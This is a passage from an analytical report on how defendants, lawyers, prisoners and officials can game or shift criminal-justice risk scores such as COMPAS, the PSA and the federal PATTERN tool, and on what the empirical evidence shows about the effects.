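The substance abuse scale in COMPAS, which contributes to the general recidivism score, covers prior treatment for alcohol or drug problems. A defendant who enters treatment and stops using drugs may therefore score higher on this item even as their real risk falls. The item makes sense as a statistical predictor, because people who have had treatment are more likely to have had a problem, but it gives defendants who know about it a reason to avoid treatment or hide it.

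Some scales mix things a person can change with things they cannot. The COMPAS scale for work and education covers current employment and job skills, but also school suspensions and poor grades. An adult can find a job or earn a high school equivalency certificate, but cannot change past suspensions or grades. PATTERN, the federal prison score, relies more on items that can change, such as completed programs.

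### The charge and the conviction

A defendant's record also depends on plea bargaining. The prosecutor chooses the charges, the defense lawyer negotiates over them, the defendant accepts or refuses the deal, and the judge passes sentence. The outcome is used to calculate the defendant's risk score at any later arrest.

In the PSA, the outcome of a pending charge can change a defendant's new-arrest score. If police arrest a 30-year-old with no record while a misdemeanor charge is pending, that charge adds 3 points. If the prosecutor drops the charge before the new arrest, it adds nothing. A guilty plea before the new arrest adds 1 point, or 3 if the sentence includes incarceration. A felony conviction would add the same 1 point as a misdemeanor. For someone who already has a misdemeanor conviction, another misdemeanor conviction adds nothing, while a felony conviction adds 1 point.

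Different plea bargains matter for COMPAS. Its criminal involvement items count arrests, so a lighter charge does not help, but they also count jail sentences of 30 days or more. A deal for 29 days keeps that item from rising. The person's conduct and real risk are the same at 29 days as at 30, so this is gaming by definition, even though it is lawful. Lawyers have more important reasons to bargain over a sentence than a future risk score, and most of the effect is probably a by-product. If the original charge was inflated, reducing it makes the score more accurate.

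How hard it is to get a better plea bargain depends heavily on the lawyer, so lowering a score by a point can be harder for a poorer defendant. Defendants have even less control over which tool an agency uses. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which one tool rated a man high risk for sexual reoffending and another rated him average.

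### Between arrest and hearing

Short pretrial tools need little more than official records, while longer ones also need information about what drives a person's behavior (Policy Research Associates, 2024). In New Jersey, which uses a short tool called the PSA, police first send a preliminary assessment to the prosecutor's office, which recommends a summons or a warrant. Pretrial staff have 48 hours from the arrest to complete the official assessment for anyone in jail on a warrant. Defendants cannot change their age, past missed hearings or convictions in that time. The manipulation cost is in effect infinite and the gaming range has no width, which is one reason to think that people can game few criminal justice scores.

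When defendants answer a questionnaire at booking, as in Broward County, they supply in the same short period the inputs that are easiest to change. Legal advice could affect those inputs, for example by prompting a client to bring proof of a job or an address. A client who talks about drug use may be supplying evidence as well as adding points to the score, and Greene and colleagues note that some legal scholars see a conflict between risk tools and the right against self-incrimination. The advice has to fit the stage of the case. *Risk and Needs Assessments*, a guide from the National Legal Aid & Defender Association, warns defenders that assessments at different stages focus on different factors, so an answer that is harmless at bail may count against the client at sentencing.

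With the PSA, lawyers do most of their work after they have the score. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and two partner organizations wrote *The New Jersey Pretrial Justice Manual* to train them for this. NACDL's form for interviewing clients has spaces for the PSA scores, for anyone who will help the client get to court, and for rent, child support and other obligations. The PSA leaves out these personal circumstances, but the lawyer can present them to the judge.

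*Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* (Robson, 2024) describes how New Jersey lawyers use the scores, based on courtroom observation and pilot interviews with ten lawyers. If the score is bad for the client, the lawyer checks the calculation, finds out which factors raised the score and tries to downplay them. The lawyer may also argue that the score misses something important, such as a record of successful treatment, or that the court may not use it because the defense did not receive it in time. If the score is good, the lawyer praises its statistical validity. The same lawyer may take both approaches on the same day. Lawyers who reject the algorithm outright lose credibility with the court.

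The PSA in New Jersey also omits federal and out-of-state records. If a defendant has a long record in another state, the prosecutor has to find and raise it, and the defense has a strong incentive to call the score accurate.

Lawyers also know which judges follow the score's recommendations strictly and which tend to detain people regardless. When the prosecution asks for an adjournment of up to three days, a defense lawyer may use the delay to try to get a different judge. Some lawyers repeatedly appeal the same judge's decisions. They rarely win, but one told Robson that it can take "six, seven, eight appeals" before the higher court sides with them, and others believe that judges change their habits to avoid more appeals.

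The lawyers try to change how much the score counts, not the score itself, so none of this is gaming. Prosecutors use the same methods for the opposite purpose, and Robson reports that the defense's efforts rarely succeed in the short term. In some cases even the lowest possible score would not help much. New Jersey presumes detention for anyone charged with murder, whatever their PSA scores.

### A simulation of the best changes

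Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*, used a computer search to find the changes that would lower a risk score most. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on ProPublica's COMPAS data to predict rearrest for a violent crime within two years. They sorted people into ten risk groups, with 1 as the lowest. Their score is not a copy of COMPAS.

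Each simulated person could make a limited number of changes, and each of the following counted as one:

- switching the type of crime in the current charge, for example from violent to theft or drugs;
- raising or lowering the degree of the charge by one step;
- adding or removing one past contact with the justice system, such as a prior conviction.

Shavit and Moses treated the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a sequence of choices in which each choice affects later options. Only the score after the last change mattered. Their program used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many sequences at random and then explores the more promising openings further. They compared it with random changes and with a greedy method that always makes the change that lowers the score most right away.

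The greedy method can go wrong because a decision tree's score changes in jumps. Suppose a person has a score of 8 and four prior convictions. Lowering the degree of the charge by one step brings the score to 7, and by two steps to 6. Removing one conviction doesn't change the score, but removing two brings it to 5. Lowering the degree is the best single change, but removing two convictions is the best pair of changes. The greedy method lowers the degree both times and ends at 6.

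Shavit and Moses prove that this problem is common. Any method that is best however many changes remain must be the greedy one, because the greedy choice is by definition the best when only one change is left. But the greedy method is reliable only if the model has no dead ends, meaning scores that no single change improves even though several changes together would. Greedy advice works for an ordinary weighted sum whose items a person can adjust freely, but it often fails for random forests and neural networks.

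Shavit and Moses ran the recidivism test on 1,000 people who started at medium or high risk. The tree search lowered the average score at least as much as the greedy method in every setting. They plot the reductions but do not state their size in the text, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the reductions.

The simulation shows which changes would improve a defendant's score from a model, but it doesn't show how defendants behave, because nobody in it faced a real decision. The program could also test unlimited cases on the model, which a defendant cannot do with COMPAS. It made removing an old conviction as easy as reducing a current charge, although a prosecutor might agree to reduce the charge and the conviction is fixed. The public data also lacked the COMPAS answers on work, education and drugs, so the simulation left out the inputs that a defendant can change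 most easily.

Shavit and Moses also trained the model with and without race and gender. Without them, people could lower their scores further on average, because the model relied more on items that the simulation let them change. Black men gained the most, and white men and Black women gained less. Age stayed in both versions because the model became highly inaccurate without it. Shavit and Moses present the larger possible reductions as a benefit to disadvantaged groups. They are a benefit if people achieve them by staying out of trouble, but the same model also lets people lower their scores further without changing their risk.

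## PATTERN, a federal prison score that people are meant to lower

Unlike courts that use the PSA, the federal prison system expects people to lower their risk scores. The First Step Act of December 2018 ordered a score that prisoners could reduce while serving their sentences, and offered them earlier release if they reached a low enough risk class. The Justice Department responded with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. *The First Step Act of 2018* (Department of Justice, 2019) quotes the Act's requirement that prisoners at every risk level have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification". PATTERN's points are public, unlike those of COMPAS, so prisoners can work out how much each change would affect their scores.

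### Points and classes

PATTERN gives each prisoner two scores. The general score estimates the chance of any rearrest (excluding most traffic offenses) or return to federal prison within three years of release, and the violent score estimates the chance of rearrest for an act of violence. Men and women have separate scoring sheets. Each score puts the person in a minimum, low, medium or high risk class, and the higher of the two classes counts.

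The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, lists the main point values for PATTERN version 1.3 in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The Bureau of Prisons has used this version since May 2022.

| Item | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from over 60 down to under 26 | 0 to 35 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 5 |
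| Criminal history, on the scale federal judges use at sentencing | 0 to 40 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 5 |
| Current offense violent | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| High school diploma or equivalent (GED) | −2 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Residential drug treatment completed | −4 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| No drug need on record | −6 | −3 | −9 | −3 |
| 1 program completed | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 or 3 programs | −6 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
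| 4 to 10 programs | −9 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 11 or more programs | −12 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| 2 or more work programs | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| **Low class** | 6 to 39 | 8 to 24 | 8 to 38 | 2 to 11 |
| **Medium class** | 40 to 54 | 25 to 31 | 39 to 52 | 12 to 17 |

The remaining items cover escapes, past violence, disciplinary reports and refusal to make court-ordered payments. A man who needs drug treatment can take 20 points off his general score and 10 off his violent score by earning a diploma, finishing residential treatment and completing every program that counts. Age and criminal history alone can add 75 points to the general score.

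The rule that people are placed in the worse of their two classes affects men and women differently. Among the men released in the year to September 2019 whom the institute put in the medium or high classes, 78% were there on both scores, so lowering only one would not have moved them out of those classes. Most of the women in those classes (62%) were there only because of the general score.

### What the low class is worth

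People without a disqualifying conviction earn 10 days of time credit for every 30 days in prison. Those classed as minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments. The first 365 days of credit make supervised release start earlier, and any further days count toward an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement.

People in the medium and high classes earn credits too, but generally cannot use them without petitioning the warden and showing that they are not a danger, are unlikely to reoffend and have tried in good faith to lower their risk. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that the Bureau approved 36 of 304 petitions between February 2023 and February 2025, all from people in the medium class. At the end of 2024 about 25,000 people in the medium and high classes were eligible to earn credits.

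Someone who has served three years and has one left has earned about 360 days of credit at the basic rate. They can leave now if they are classed as low risk, but will almost certainly serve the fourth year if they are classed as medium risk. Scoring below the cut-off between low and medium is therefore worth far more than it was in Kentucky, so the gaming range above the cut-off should be wide.

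The later credits, which go toward halfway houses and home confinement, are applied less reliably. GAO found that the Bureau applied all the credits due toward supervised release for 98% of the people GAO checked, but all the credits due toward halfway houses and home confinement for only about 29%. Staff gave a shortage of beds as one reason.

People earn the credits for being in "earning status", which they keep unless they decline a recommended program, go into disciplinary segregation or do one of a few other things. The Bureau of Prisons' *A Win for Staff and Prison Reform* (2025) describes the credits as an incentive to take part in programs, but GAO points out that a person can earn them without ever attending one. Courses help mainly by lowering the score, and the benefit is large only for someone whose score they can move across the low cut-off.

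### From 42 to 38

For example, a 34-year-old woman might have 7 to 9 criminal history points, an untreated drug need, no diploma, no history of violence and no disciplinary reports. Her general score is 42 (18 for age plus 24 for criminal history), which is medium. Her violent score is 6 (3 plus 3), which is low. The general score therefore decides her class.

Completing one program takes 2 points off her score and leaves her at 40, still in the medium class. Completing a second takes off 4 points in total and brings her to 38, the highest score in the low class. Her violent score falls to 4, which is still in the low class, so her final class is low. A third program would not lower her scores further, because completing three programs earns the same points as completing two.

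She can also cross the cutoff in other ways. Earning a GED, completing residential drug treatment, and turning 41 each take 6 points off her score. Completing two work programs takes off 4.

She cannot get the 9 points off that a woman with no drug need on record receives, which is more than the 6 for finishing residential treatment. If her drug use had never been recorded, she would have started at 33, in the low-risk category. A prisoner who knows how the score is calculated therefore has a reason not to disclose unrecorded drug use.

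Reaching 38 is not quite enough, because people generally have to be in the low or minimum class at two reassessments in a row before they can use their credits. Reassessments are due every 180 days, or every 90 days in their last year in prison. If she gets one minor disciplinary report in the meantime, her score rises to 45, with 1 point added for the report and 6 because it is less than three months old. The 6 points fall to zero over a year, but the 1 point stays for as long as the report counts, which can be ten years. That leaves her at 39, in the medium class, until she lowers her score by another point.

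### What a completed course shows

The points for programs are based on old records, in which people who finished more courses were less likely to be rearrested. The courses may have changed people, or people who had already decided to give up crime may have signed up for more courses. The score predicts equally well either way, as long as nobody takes a course for the points. If the second explanation is right, the item will lose some of its predictive value once people do, because a completed course will no longer identify the people who wanted to change.

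People can easily satisfy the program item without changing. PATTERN scores completed programs regardless of their length or content, so a course in adult continuing education counts as much as residential treatment for sex offenders. The Bureau of Prisons does not class adult continuing education as a program that reduces reoffending. The work item is even looser, because anyone who has worked at least one day for UNICOR, the federal prison industries, is scored as having completed a work program.

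People can lower their scores by joining the waiting list for GED classes. The institute built and tested the score on the assumption that the points for GED enrollment go to people who are in class, but it found that the Bureau also gives them to people on the waiting list. *The 40-Month Wait* (2026), an article on BOP Reform, a site that reports on federal prisons, cites the Bureau's inspector general for an average wait of 40 months for the literacy program as of September 2025. A place on the list lowers a woman's score by 3 points. The woman with a score of 42 could join it, finish a single program and score 37.

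There is little evidence that the courses themselves reduce crime. By September 2025 the Bureau had completed evaluations of 2 of its 48 approved programs, prison industries and anger management, and it rejected the results of the first. Among people who went back to prison, those who had completed anger management did so after 20 months on average, compared with 17 months for those who had not. The evaluators did not state whether this difference was statistically significant. Completing anger management also does not lower a PATTERN score. Only 10 of the approved programs do, along with 1 of the 73 approved "productive activities".

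The records also have problems. GAO found a record of someone who waited more than 200 days for a program that usually takes six to nine months, then joined and completed it on the same day. GAO attributed this to bad data. It judged completion records generally accurate, but not records of who was attending or waiting. Since September 2026, a new office has overseen credits and programs across all federal prisons (Bureau of Prisons, 2026).

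Some of the courses surely help some people. But the points are based on completion, so a prisoner who wants a low risk classification has an incentive to pick the shortest course. The choice may be narrow, since 10 of the 16 prisoners whose files GAO read had been on a waiting list for more than two years. Waiting lists hinder gaming and real improvement equally.

### Who moved down, and whether they reoffended less

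The National Institute of Justice followed 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. About 34,000 of them had at least two assessments, so the researchers could compare their first and last scores.

The average general score fell by 7.5 points for men and 7.7 for women. On that score, about 30% of each group ended in a lower class than they started in, about 67% stayed in the same class and 3% to 4% moved to a higher one. Many of the downward moves would not have unlocked any credits, because they were from high to medium or from low to minimum. The share of men whose final class was minimum or low rose from 40.4% to 49.9%, and the share of women from 75.2% to 82.0%.

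Aging accounted for 32% of the drop in men's general scores and 47% of the drop in their violent scores. For women, the figures were 17% and 7%.

People who moved down did reoffend less:

| General class at last assessment | Men rearrested or returned within three years | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than at first | 35.5% | 22.7% |
| The same | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Higher than at first | 64.8% | 55.9% |

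These groups started at different levels of risk. For example, nobody who began in the minimum class could move down, and the people who stayed in the same class include those who were high-risk throughout. After adjusting for the first score, each one-point drop in a person's general score was associated with about 6% lower odds of reoffending, for men and women alike. By that measure, the woman who goes from 42 to 38 has odds about a fifth lower. If she started with the medium class's average 56% chance of reoffending, she would end at about 50%, while the average in the low class, which she has now joined, is 34%.

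The 6% is an average over every way of losing a point, including birthdays and months without a disciplinary report, so it does not show how much risk changes when someone loses a point by taking classes. No one in the study could have gamed PATTERN, because the score and the credits were introduced in January 2020, after they had all left prison. The researchers calculated their scores later from old files. The study therefore shows that falling scores went with falling risk when prisoners had nothing to gain from a lower score. Evidence on how they respond to an incentive has to come from elsewhere. The institute expected its next review to include the first people whom the Bureau had scored before release, but it also expected the pandemic to make the results harder to interpret. In January 2026, GAO still listed the August 2024 review as the latest.

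### Changes that prisoners had no part in

PATTERN's first official review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored, coded and defined the items. The published scoring forms also contained typos. The Bureau corrected the forms but kept the old weights until version 1.3, which the developers rebuilt from corrected data. Version 1.3 counts the number of serious disciplinary reports only for men and the time since the last such report only for women. A sex offense conviction adds 2 points to a man's general score and nothing to any other score.

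Until August 2021, staff also added up reassessment scores by hand. In a submission printed in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that technical and human errors had put tens of thousands of people in the wrong class.

In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cut-offs for the general scores. The change raised the line between low and medium, so people who had scored just above the old line became low-risk without lowering their scores. In the standard model, an agency that expects gaming tightens its cut-off, but the Justice Department loosened this one, in part because the old cut-offs disadvantaged some racial groups more than others.

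The change of cut-offs did not remove the underlying problem. At the same general score, Black men in the 2019 group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men. Going by the 5% to 6% change in odds per point, that gap is worth roughly six or seven points. A Black man at 45 was therefore about as likely to reoffend as a white man at 39, but the first is medium and the second is low. He would need two programs to reach the class that a white man with the same risk already has. (On the violent score the error runs the other way, and Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score.)

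Even a correct score can be late. GAO found that the Bureau of Prisons did the first reassessment on time for only 70% to 79% of people, depending on what it was assessing. When a reassessment is late, people wait longer to show two low results in a row.

### Frank Delorenzo's arithmetic

Delorenzo was sentenced in 2021 to 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery. In April 2022 his general score was 68 and his violent score was 44. A year later they were 55 and 40, and six months after that they had not changed, although he had kept taking programs. He calculated that by taking every available program he could reach the medium class before his release, but not the low one. By March 2024 he had 290 days of credit that he could not use. Representing himself in federal court, he argued that PATTERN broke the Act's promise of a meaningful opportunity.

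The published point values support his claim. To be low-risk, he had to lose 16 points on each score. He had already earned 9 of the 12 points available for completing programs on the general score. Even if he had no diploma, drug treatment or work program, and so had the most room to improve, completing everything would lower his general score by another 11 points, to 44, and his violent score by 7, to 33. Moving into the next age band would then bring them to 37 and 29, which would make his general score low but leave his violent score medium.

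The judge dismissed *Delorenzo v. Nunley* in September 2025 (Ballou, 2025). He accepted that Delorenzo might not be in prison long enough to reach the low class. But he held that the Act guarantees prisoners a chance to lower their class, not their sentence, and that Delorenzo had that chance because he was one point away from medium. Other courts had already ruled that the Attorney General could include static items.

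Delorenzo was one point from medium only on the general score. His violent score of 40 was also high, and the medium class on that scale stops at 31. Ballou said any of three things would move him to medium: a work program, non-residential drug treatment or six more programs. Each takes 1 point off the violent score, so none would have changed his final class. Ballou also credited him with cutting his general score from above 68 to 55. Some of that drop may be due to version 1.3, which replaced the older scoring sheet between the two assessments.

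The legal reading is defensible because the Act refers to classification, but it creates a weak incentive. Moving from high to medium would have slightly improved Delorenzo's chances on a petition and done little else. He kept taking programs anyway, perhaps because he wanted to take them or because participation can also earn extra phone calls and visits.

Some men cannot reach PATTERN's low-risk class through courses until they are older. A 28-year-old with 10 to 12 criminal history points and an untreated drug need starts at 60 on the general score, even if he has never been violent or broken a prison rule. Courses can take off at most 20 points, which leaves him at 40, one point too high for the low class. At 30 he loses 7 points for age, which puts the low class within reach. Courses he finished at 28 still count then, so he has a reason to start early if he is serving ten years, but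 PATTERN gives him no reason to if he is due out at 29.

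## Evidence from courts, prisons and parole

No study appears to have measured how many defendants change their own scores to get just below a cut-off. In the standard model, these defendants would cluster just below the cut-off and leave a gap above it, and anyone with a state's risk records could look for that pattern. A few economists have examined scores around a cut-off to check that people on either side were alike, so that they could measure the benefit of being in the better class. Those checks are the closest to a direct test. The rest of the evidence is indirect and concerns the answers people give, how prisoners behave, what a falling score means, and what officials do to scores.

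### Scores on either side of the line

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia's courts adopted statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies. The state set the cut-off to identify the quarter with the lowest risk, and the sentencing form recommends diversion (probation or a shorter term instead of the usual jail or prison sentence) for anyone below it. People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be sent to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. A separate score for sex offenders raises the maximum recommended sentence in steps. People just above its first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it.

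Despite these stakes, Stevenson and Doleac saw no obvious bunching of scores at either cut-off, though their data could easily hide a modest amount. The points are whole numbers, often multiples of three, so some totals are much more common than their neighbors whether or not anyone games the score. They therefore relied mainly on a second check, which compares the people on the two sides of each cut-off. If officials were moving sympathetic defendants below a cut-off, those just below it should, for example, be younger or have shorter records than those just above. Stevenson and Doleac found no jump in age, gender, race, recent convictions, type of offense or the sentence that the guidelines recommended. This check works well for detecting officials who favor certain kinds of people, but is weaker at detecting gaming that all kinds of defendants do equally.

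Defendants had little room to game this score. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the form, and most of it concerns age, gender, the current offense and the criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more past incarcerations add 9. The only items a defendant could easily change or misstate were employment and marital status, and a later revision dropped such items. The absence of a pile-up is therefore stronger evidence about Virginia's officials than about its defendants.

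A test for bunching also cannot detect defendants who avoided being scored. About 30% of defendants who seemed to qualify for a score did not get one. Part of the gap comes from imperfect records of who qualified, but the state's sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that officials are less likely to fill in the form when a plea deal already fixes the sentence.

Two studies of prisons tested whether prisoners' background characteristics jumped at score cut-offs. Georgia's parole guidelines gave each new prisoner 1 to 20 points, with more points meaning lower risk, the reverse of most scores in criminal justice. Kuziemko, in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, found that the typical prisoner with 8 points, the last high-risk score, served over three months longer than one with 9, but the background characteristics she tested did not jump between the two. Chen and Shapiro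 (2006) also found no jump at the cut-offs of the score that assigns federal prisoners to security levels. But Georgia calculated its points on arrival from facts such as age and past record, which prisoners could not change to cross a cut-off, so these results do not show what happens with a score that has many dynamic items.

### Do false answers spoil the prediction?

A defendant's lies in an interview may not show up in the distribution of scores, especially if the defendant does not know the cut-off. Such lies do not necessarily make the score useless. Mills, Loza and Kroner (2003), in *Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability*, concluded that offenders' self-reports could still predict reoffending even when some offenders were trying to make a good impression.

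In 1999, Washington State's corrections department began using the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which has 54 questions on topics including criminal history, work, money, family, friends, drugs and attitudes. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2003) followed 22,533 people for two years after they entered the community. The full score had a correlation of 0.25 with a new felony, and the criminal history questions alone had a correlation of 0.26. The attitude questions had a correlation of 0.12 but did not improve the prediction of felonies once the other answers were known. The questions on emotional problems had a correlation of 0.01.

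False answers about attitudes or emotions can do little to make felony predictions worse, because true answers contributed little to them. They can still change how the state treats the person. The LSI-R gives an answer about attitudes as much weight as a past conviction, and each extra point was associated with a felony rate about 1.1 percentage points higher. A person who avoids five points by answering falsely therefore looks about 5.5 percentage points less likely to commit a felony, although nothing about them has changed.

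These scores date from 1999 and early 2000, before Washington began to classify people by risk in 2001. The people who answered had less reason to lie than those who came later, so the weak items were probably weak for some other reason. Because of this timing, the study also cannot show how well the items worked once the answers had consequences.

The same honest answer can also produce different scores, depending on which pretrial officer records it. These officers interview defendants and prepare the score for the judge. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people who work in the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and on visits to eight places. Virginia's pretrial score is a different tool from the one its courts use at sentencing. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, on or off the books, and said 20 hours was the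 state's rule. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs.

Officers assessed drug use just as inconsistently. The state's manual counts past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but sets no time limit. One officer looked for convictions, counseling or failed tests, while another relied on conversation alone. She told Riley that "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict. Because truthful answers vary so much, a researcher would struggle to identify false ones from the scores.

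Refusing to answer is risky too. A public defender told Riley that courts treat a missing score as a failure to cooperate and hold it against the client. Pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff reported refusals that never happened, to avoid arranging interviews.

### Prisoners with something to gain

There is better evidence on whether people change their conduct when an assessment decides their release. In 1998 Georgia began requiring people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90% of their sentences, which effectively ended parole for them. Other prisoners could still leave early if the parole board thought it safe. Kuziemko compared how the two groups changed. After the reform, prisoners who had lost the chance of parole broke more rules, finished fewer rehabilitation programs and returned to prison at higher rates than those who had kept it.

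Prisoners returned to prison more often after parole ended, so at least some of their earlier effort was probably real improvement. If they had only been trying to impress the board, ending parole would have led to more rule-breaking and fewer completed courses, but they would have reoffended as often as before.

Other results from Georgia support this reading. Kuziemko used the jump between 8 and 9 points to estimate that an extra month in prison lowers the chance of return within three years by 1.3 percentage points. If the 90% rule kept people in prison longer, that alone should have reduced reoffending, so losing the incentive may have done more harm than the net result suggests. The board also seems to have judged risk well, so prisoners who wanted to impress it had good reason to become less dangerous. In 1981 Georgia released hundreds of prisoners before their recommended dates to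 cut the prison population. Among people who had served the same time, those whom the board had meant to keep longer were more likely to return.

The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform, although they had committed different crimes. A later result was in the same direction. GCN (2024), a news site for government officials, reports that a truth-in-sentencing law, which limits early release, raised the share of people who returned to prison within three years by 4.8 percentage points, or 23%, compared with people sentenced just before the law.

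Can the federal prison system expect the same from PATTERN? Kuziemko warns that her results apply to parole boards with discretion and not to rules that take a set amount off a sentence for good behavior or a finished course, which Georgia did not have. The difference matters for gaming. A federal prisoner can look up the cheapest way to lower a PATTERN score. Someone who faces a parole board does not know exactly what will persuade it, and real change may be the safest bet. A board also has room to ask what a person learned in a course. (It may also be easier to charm. Kuziemko mentions the possibility that would-be offenders overrate their ability to manipulate a board.)

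California's 1994 three-strikes law set a much harsher cut-off. For a person with two convictions for serious or violent crimes, almost any further felony could bring 25 years to life. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two strikes with people who had stood trial for a second strike but been convicted of a lesser offense. The first group had 17% to 20% fewer felony arrests. Both groups had faced similar charges, so the threat of a third strike is the most likely reason for the difference.

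*I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) also found that the law reduced crime among people with strikes. But those with two strikes who did offend were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. Once a minor felony could bring the same sentence as a robbery, they had less reason to stop at the minor felony.

Risk scores can have a mild version of this problem, because someone too far into the high-risk class to hope to leave it loses nothing by adding more points.

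### When a lower score means lower risk

The National Institute of Justice found that, among people who had nothing to gain from a lower PATTERN score, those whose scores fell reoffended less. Federal probation offers similar evidence, though a little more depends on the score there. Officers periodically assess people with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which turns 15 items on criminal history, work, drugs, friends and attitudes into a score from 0 to 18 and one of four risk levels. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, cite several studies that found a relationship between changes in the score and later arrests.

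The reward for a lower risk level was small. Officers made an average of 1.1 contacts a month about a low-risk person, including calls to family or employers, and 3.3 about a high-risk person. Few people would fake a year of steady work to avoid the extra contacts. So the link between falling scores and fewer arrests held in a system that gave people little reason to game it. It may be weaker where a lower risk class brings release a year early.

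Completing a course can also lower assessed risk without lowering real risk, even when everyone acts in good faith. In England and Wales, completing a prison sex offender treatment program counted towards a lower assessment of risk. Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017), in *Impact Evaluation of the Prison-Based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, compared 2,562 prisoners who had started the program with 13,219 similar prisoners who had not. Over an average of about eight years, 10.0% of those who had started it committed another sexual offense, compared with 8.0% of those who had not.

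The prisoners were not assigned at random, so the first group may have been more dangerous in ways the records missed. This could explain the difference, which is small. But these figures make a large benefit from the course unlikely, and anyone who read a certificate as a sign of lower risk was probably wrong, even if no prisoner cheated.

### Officials who change the score

The clearest accounts of gaming in criminal justice come from officials who change other people's scores. A pretrial officer in Riley's study said that when a defendant is "on the cusp" between a recommendation for release and one against it, he goes back and changes the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changes. It usually doesn't. When it does, he sometimes keeps the new answer if he thinks it is legitimate.

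The officer behaves as the standard model expects a defendant to. He knows the rule, tests which inputs matter and changes answers only near the cut-off. He also has the advantage of testing answers on the real software, with almost no effort per attempt. The two items he adjusts are the ones on which his colleagues already disagree, so it is hard to call a changed answer false.

Officers in Virginia can also officially depart from the score by recording an override, a recommendation different from the tool's, which they must justify in writing. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations. Officers who want to go further can leave the recommendation alone and describe "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which does not count toward the limit. The state questioned one officer because he used overrides so freely, but never punished him. Other officers refuse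 to override at all because they believe the tool works best untouched.

In places without an override, staff find other ways to influence judges. Another participant said that the head of one pretrial service brings cake to the judges' meetings and has arranged for her supervisors to add their own account of each defendant to the file.

The pretrial officers in Riley's study gave several reasons for overriding the tool. Some thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, a concern unrelated to the rearrests and missed court dates that the tool predicts. Others worried about how a release would look. One said that he recommends against bond in rape cases, even when the tool recommends release, so that nobody can blame pretrial services if the person attacks someone else. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," he explained. Albright found that release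 recommendations protected Kentucky judges from blame. The officer in Virginia had no such protection, and one agency there prints a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendation is automatic.

Riley sorts these practices by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. Unlike a formal override, which leaves a record with a name on it, a changed answer about drug use looks like any other answer. Her interviews cannot show how common this is, because she chose many of the places for having won grants to reduce their jail populations, and because people may not admit to everything. But officers described the practice to her openly, which suggests they did not see it as cheating.

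### Overrides in federal probation

The federal probation system records both the original risk level and the level the officer chose, so researchers can count and check overrides. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten examined 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers had overridden 9.4% of them, and only 2% of those overrides lowered the level. About half of the low-risk people with an override were moved directly to the highest level.

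Afterwards, people were rearrested at the rate that their original level predicted:

| Original level | Level after override | Rearrested within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low (no override) | 4.0% |
| Low | High | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | Low/moderate (no override) | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate | High | 10.8% |
| High | High (no override) | 32.0% |

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, repeated the exercise with 259,571 people and two years of arrests. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who is rearrested has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who is not, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among the 10.6% of people whose risk levels officers overrode, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the officers' levels.

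Most of the loss in predictive accuracy came from a policy rather than from officers' judgment. Federal rules let officers move anyone convicted of a sex offense up to the highest risk level while they look into the case, and 93% of people with this kind of override ended up there. The AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, because a label that nearly everyone shares cannot distinguish people who will reoffend from those who won't. Officers' discretionary overrides lowered the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63. The most common reason for these was a drug or alcohol problem, which the PCRA already includes, so officers were in effect counting it twice. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, had more to do with an officer's workload than with the chance of a new crime.

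Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues review several Canadian studies in which overrides also made the risk levels less accurate. Accuracy fell even in a sample of 3,646 people in which most overrides lowered the level. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy fell slightly with overrides, but the drop was not statistically significant.

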